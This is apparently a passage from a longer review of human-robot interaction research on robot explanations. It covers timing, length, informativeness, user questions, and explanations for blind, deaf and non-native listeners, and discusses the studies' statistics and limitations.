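An obvious rule is to explain whatever surprises people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested whether surprise predicts wanting an explanation. A belief-desire-intention robot's software separately tracks what the robot takes to be true, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. Thirty-three people from universities read about a kitchen robot doing unexpected things. In a typical case, the robot is told to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it leaves them on the table and goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding anything.

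People rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the fitted model is right, someone who isn't surprised at all has a 42 per cent chance of wanting an explanation, and someone in the middle of the scale has an 89 per cent chance. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the analysis appears to treat the answers as independent.

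The direction of the result is plausible, though, and it fits a larger experiment. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something. They rated an explanation of the robot's reasons as one of the two best responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

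A robot can't keep asking people how surprised they are, so Wang and colleagues wrote a program that guesses their surprise. For each action, it stores a list of the actions that people would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. The designer can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. The program can also keep a separate list for each person, so that the robot explains itself to a guest without repeating explanations its owner has already heard.

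The program ran in a simulated household, without users. With this program, R5 would go quiet when stuck in a corner, as it would with a limit on repeated phrases. A list of pairs can't represent that the tenth reversal in a row is surprising even if no single reversal is. The robot might do better by watching the person. *Questioning the Robot* (Kontogiorgos and Shah, 2025) looks at using people's non-verbal cues to estimate when they need an explanation.

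### Before the failure or after it?

Some failures are predictable, so the robot can explain them before they happen. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people online videos of the robot Fetch trying to take a screw from a bin and put it in a caddy. In each video, the bin was empty, a researcher moved it, or the caddy was out of reach. Each person watched three videos, each with a different kind of explanation.

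In one version, Fetch said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it waited for an action to fail and then named that action, saying, for example, that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it. In the third, its software kept checking the conditions the task depended on, such as whether the caddy was within reach. As soon as a condition failed, Fetch named the problem and said what it would be unable to do. People then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

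| Actual cause | Correct after "I could not complete my task" | Correct after a late explanation naming the failed action | Correct after an early explanation naming the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early explanation did best every time, and 127 of the 186 people preferred it. But it also gave the cause, which the late one did not, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from timing. Most of it probably came from the content. Fetch gave its bare statement of failure and its late explanation at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the late explanation as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76 on a seven-point scale), so even their opinion of the timing seems to have depended on what Fetch said.

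The late explanation also misled people about the empty bin. Of those who heard it, 52 per cent wrongly concluded that the bin held screws Fetch had failed to detect, compared with 5 per cent of those who heard only that Fetch had failed. Fetch's statement that it had not detected a screw was true, but it suggests a camera fault more than an empty bin.

A fairer comparison would be with a robot that named the cause after failing, and people might diagnose its failures about as well. Speaking early is mainly useful because somebody can refill the bin before the robot wastes a trip. But an early explanation is a prediction, so it can be a false alarm. One participant thought the robot could reasonably try to solve the problem itself before reporting it.

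An explanation may also take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot had given a reason. Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed this benefit.

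### How long should an explanation be?

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi compared short and detailed explanations in videos of robots moving and folding cloth. A short explanation might be "Placing the cloth", and the detailed version would add that it was going on the left side. The explanations came either with every action or only when something went wrong or the plan changed. The researchers recruited 85 people online and analysed data from about 58 after quality checks.

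| Explanation | People | Average score (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, in real time | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, in real time | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, at an error or change of plan | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, at an error or change of plan | 6 | 6.73 |

People given short explanations in real time scored highest, and those given detailed ones when the plan changed came second. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the second-place group had six people and scored a tenth of a point more than the group given no explanation. Nair and colleagues use the score as a subjective measure of transparency, but up to six of its eight points come from putting shuffled clips of the video in order. The other two come from questions about the robot's intention, what people expected it to do and how confident they were. Someone could get nearly full marks by following what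 happened without understanding why the robot did it.

Word count may be the wrong measure of how much a robot should say. Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5, and people preferred to hear the reason for an action and little else. Naming only the action scored 1.53, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59. The highest-rated kind, at 4.38, gave the circumstance that had led to the action, such as the dishwasher being closed. Also mentioning an irrelevant action lowered the score to 4.06. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and long lists of its intentions scored 3.34.

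The kitchen users already knew the goal because they had given the order themselves, whereas visitors in the R5 experiments had no idea what the robot was for. This would explain why the goal scored low in the kitchen, even though "Detect Human" was probably the most useful phrase in the R5 experiments.

Participants in *REX* (2024) trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied, when it gave the reasoning behind a conflict and its repair than when it named only the type of conflict. These findings are based on participants' ratings, but they agree with Robb and colleagues' results.

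If the same thing keeps going wrong, the robot could explain it fully once and briefly afterwards. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) tried this with 55 people who worked with the robot Baxter to fill a shelf over four rounds. When Baxter failed to handle an object, it told the person how to help. At the lowest level of detail, it said "I can't carry the object" and "Carry it for me." At the middle level, it added that the object was too heavy for its arm, and at the highest, it also mentioned the last step that had worked. The level stayed the same in every round for some people and dropped after the first round for others.

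Whether people fixed the problem depended on the type of failure as well as the level of explanation. Their satisfaction in a given round depended partly on what Baxter had told them earlier. "I can't carry the object" is a poor explanation for a newcomer but perhaps a good reminder for someone who has already heard about the weight limit. In pilot tests, people who heard the short explanations also needed some movement from the robot to understand the failure, so the researchers had Baxter shake its head and act out the problem.

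### Choosing the sentence that tells the listener most

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* presents a method for choosing the most useful steps of a robot's plan to describe, instead of describing every step in order. The robot keeps an estimate of what the listener thinks it might be doing. For each statement it could make, it calculates how much more probable the listener would then consider its real plan, and it picks the statement with the largest increase.

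Suppose a nurse meets a hospital robot and thinks it is equally likely to be fetching dirty sheets or delivering lunch. It is in fact fetching sheets. Both jobs take it along the main corridor. Fetching sheets always involves the lift, while only one lunch delivery in four does. The robot can say one of three sentences:

| Sentence | Chance it would be true if fetching sheets | Chance it would be true if delivering lunch | Nurse's belief in "sheets" afterwards | Information gained |
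|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will go along the main corridor." | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| "I will take the lift." | 100% | 25% | 80% | 0.68 bits |
| "I will pick up the dirty sheets." | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

The 80 per cent comes from Bayes' rule: 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. The information gained is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new belief to the old one, so the sentence about the lift gives log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.68 bits. The nurse starts with one bit of uncertainty, as in a coin toss. The sentence about the sheets removes all of it, while the sentence about the corridor removes none, although it is just as true and comes first in the plan.

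The method never has the robot mention an action that isn't in its plan, because the listener would then rule out the real plan. The robot's statements therefore match its plan, but the plan may still be a bad one, and the method doesn't give reasons for it.

In tests on standard planning problems, the method tended to begin with the actions that achieve the goal, which usually come near the end of a plan. Once the first tenth of the actions had been described, describing the plan backwards was on average as informative as the method. A designer who can't build a model of the listener could therefore get much of the benefit by describing the plan backwards.

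Ten people then tried the method on a computer. In each of 12 scenarios, a robot in a simulated warehouse planned to collect two objects and leave through one of three doors. People read its plan one sentence at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options. The version in plan order began "I will navigate to the central corridor," while the informative version began with the two objects and the door.

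People who read the informative version were right 85 per cent of the time after a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. To do as well, readers needed half the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in normal order. Both differences were significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014).

These results come from a small group who had a thorough introduction to the warehouse and read text on a screen. The robot also started with a roughly correct estimate of what the listener knew, but a robot in a corridor would have to guess whether it was talking to an engineer or a lost visitor. People also don't always want to know the robot's goal. The nurse may want to know about the sheets, but someone standing in the robot's way needs to know which way it will turn.

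### What do people want to ask?

Designers could also find out what people want to know. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,893 questions collected from 100 people who had watched videos of household robots and read short reports of their work. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each one.

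The largest category of questions, at 21.4 per cent, was about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it had cooked the food. Questions about its abilities made up 12.6 per cent and questions about how well it had done 10.7 per cent. Why-questions, the subject of most research on explanation, came fourth with 9.8 per cent. Their importance rating, 3.58, was the second lowest, just above that of questions about the robot's mental states. Questions about possible problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", had the highest rating, 4.01.

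This is compatible with the finding that people want reasons, because most of the robots in the videos were doing their jobs without trouble, which is when people are least interested in a reason. The instructions also required four questions per scenario, so many of the questions may be ones nobody would have bothered to ask a real robot.

People's questions depended on what they had already seen. Questions about details of the task made up 36 per cent of the total after a written report but 16 per cent after a video. Narration of a robot's movements may therefore be more useful to an owner who has been out all day than to someone watching. People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts, while experienced people asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions.

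A robot that only announces its current action can't answer the question about dropped clothing, since nothing has dropped. To answer it, the robot would need to take questions and have access to either its own rules or a record of what it did last time.

### Listeners who cannot see

Blind people can't use most of the alternatives to speech, such as a projection, a screen or a robot's glance. A robotic guide dog can signal a turn through its handle, but a tug can't convey that there is a chair ahead or that one route has fewer doors. Braille is hard to read on the move because the person's hand is on the handle. Guiding blind people is the strongest case for speech, and two research groups tested it in 2026 with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

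Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, recruited seven people as legally blind, a category that includes some people with limited sight, and later excluded one who did not meet the vision requirement. Each person asked to go to a conference room and walked there with the robot three times. On one walk, the robot was silent after they had agreed on the destination. On another, it described the surroundings as they walked, saying for example that they were approaching an office door. On the remaining walk, it also described the possible routes beforehand, including how long they would take and how many doors there were.

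| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Silent on the way | Surroundings | Surroundings and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is more helpful than other tools | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| I can easily communicate with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I would prefer a guide dog | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

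The fullest version scored highest for usefulness, helpfulness and communication. But with six people, one person changing one answer by one point shifts the average by 0.17, which is the entire drop in safety. Hayamizu and colleagues count the last row in the robot's favour, but they worded the question so that a higher number favours the real dog. An expert steered the robot by remote control in every trial, so the ratings don't measure how people would feel about its speech if it navigated by itself and made mistakes.

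A separate simulation suggests that a longer explanation can be worth the time when it helps the listener choose between destinations. Another language model played the blind person and chose between places that would do equally well, such as two water fountains. Describing the routes added about 12 seconds of talk but saved about 59 seconds of walking, because the simulated person picked the closer place. The simulation covered only three tasks, and a real person might have reasons to choose the longer route.

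In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, the robot did navigate by itself. It led 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians, and a language model wrote its remarks, with a limit of eight words. Only two of the 12 were blind or partially sighted, and the others wore eye masks. The researchers compared three amounts of context:

- The model received only the obstacles, and the robot spoke about every three seconds. Satisfaction averaged 3.30 out of 5.
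- The model received the obstacles and the planned route, again about every three seconds. Satisfaction averaged 3.74.
- The model received the route and a longer history of obstacles, about every two seconds. Satisfaction averaged 3.26.

The middle version did significantly better than the last (p = 0.038 after correction), but not significantly better than the first. The last version differed in both the amount of context and the frequency of speech, so either could explain its low score. Frequency seems the more likely cause. At 150 words a minute, eight words take 3.2 seconds, so a robot that used its full allowance every two seconds would talk continuously.

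The sighted participants found this excessive, but the two blind participants did not report being overloaded. They liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and again nearby. Some sighted participants wanted exact distances, while one blind participant preferred words like "near" and also asked for the size of objects. Two people are too few to determine how much a guide robot should say, but their answers are a reason not to rely on sighted people wearing masks to decide it.

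Both blind participants also trusted the robot because it sounded definite; one said it "wasn't guessing". But the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and it couldn't detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. A blind person can't check an announcement by looking down the corridor, as a sighted person might, and may discover a mistake only by acting on it. The robot should therefore say when it is unsure, even if people find that less reassuring.

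Speech can also mask sounds that a blind person needs to hear. Hayamizu and colleagues point out that guide dog handlers choose the route themselves, partly by touch and echolocation (judging their surroundings from echoes). Blind pedestrians also listen for footsteps and traffic, and a remark at the wrong moment could drown out the sound of a car. A guide robot should probably give its explanation before reaching the kerb and then stay quiet. Both experiments took place indoors, so neither tested this.

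### Listeners who cannot hear or do not know the language

Deaf people can't hear a robot's spoken explanations, and the experiments that favour speech rarely include them. LeMasurier and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, who had to identify a phrase in an audio clip before they could take part. That check is sensible for a study of spoken explanations, but the results therefore come from the people whom spoken English suits best.

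Text on a screen would help many deaf people, but it is less helpful for those whose first language is a sign language and who read English as a second language. A person who is deaf and blind would need a signal through touch.

A longer or better-timed sentence doesn't help people who don't speak the robot's language. Translation software can help if the robot can identify which language to use, but in a public place it may have several listeners who speak different ones. Listening may take more attention even for people who know the language fairly well, as it did for the non-native speakers in Kunar and colleagues' study. Showing the same short sentence on a screen would let them read it at their own speed, and a simple picture beside it might help some people who can't read it.
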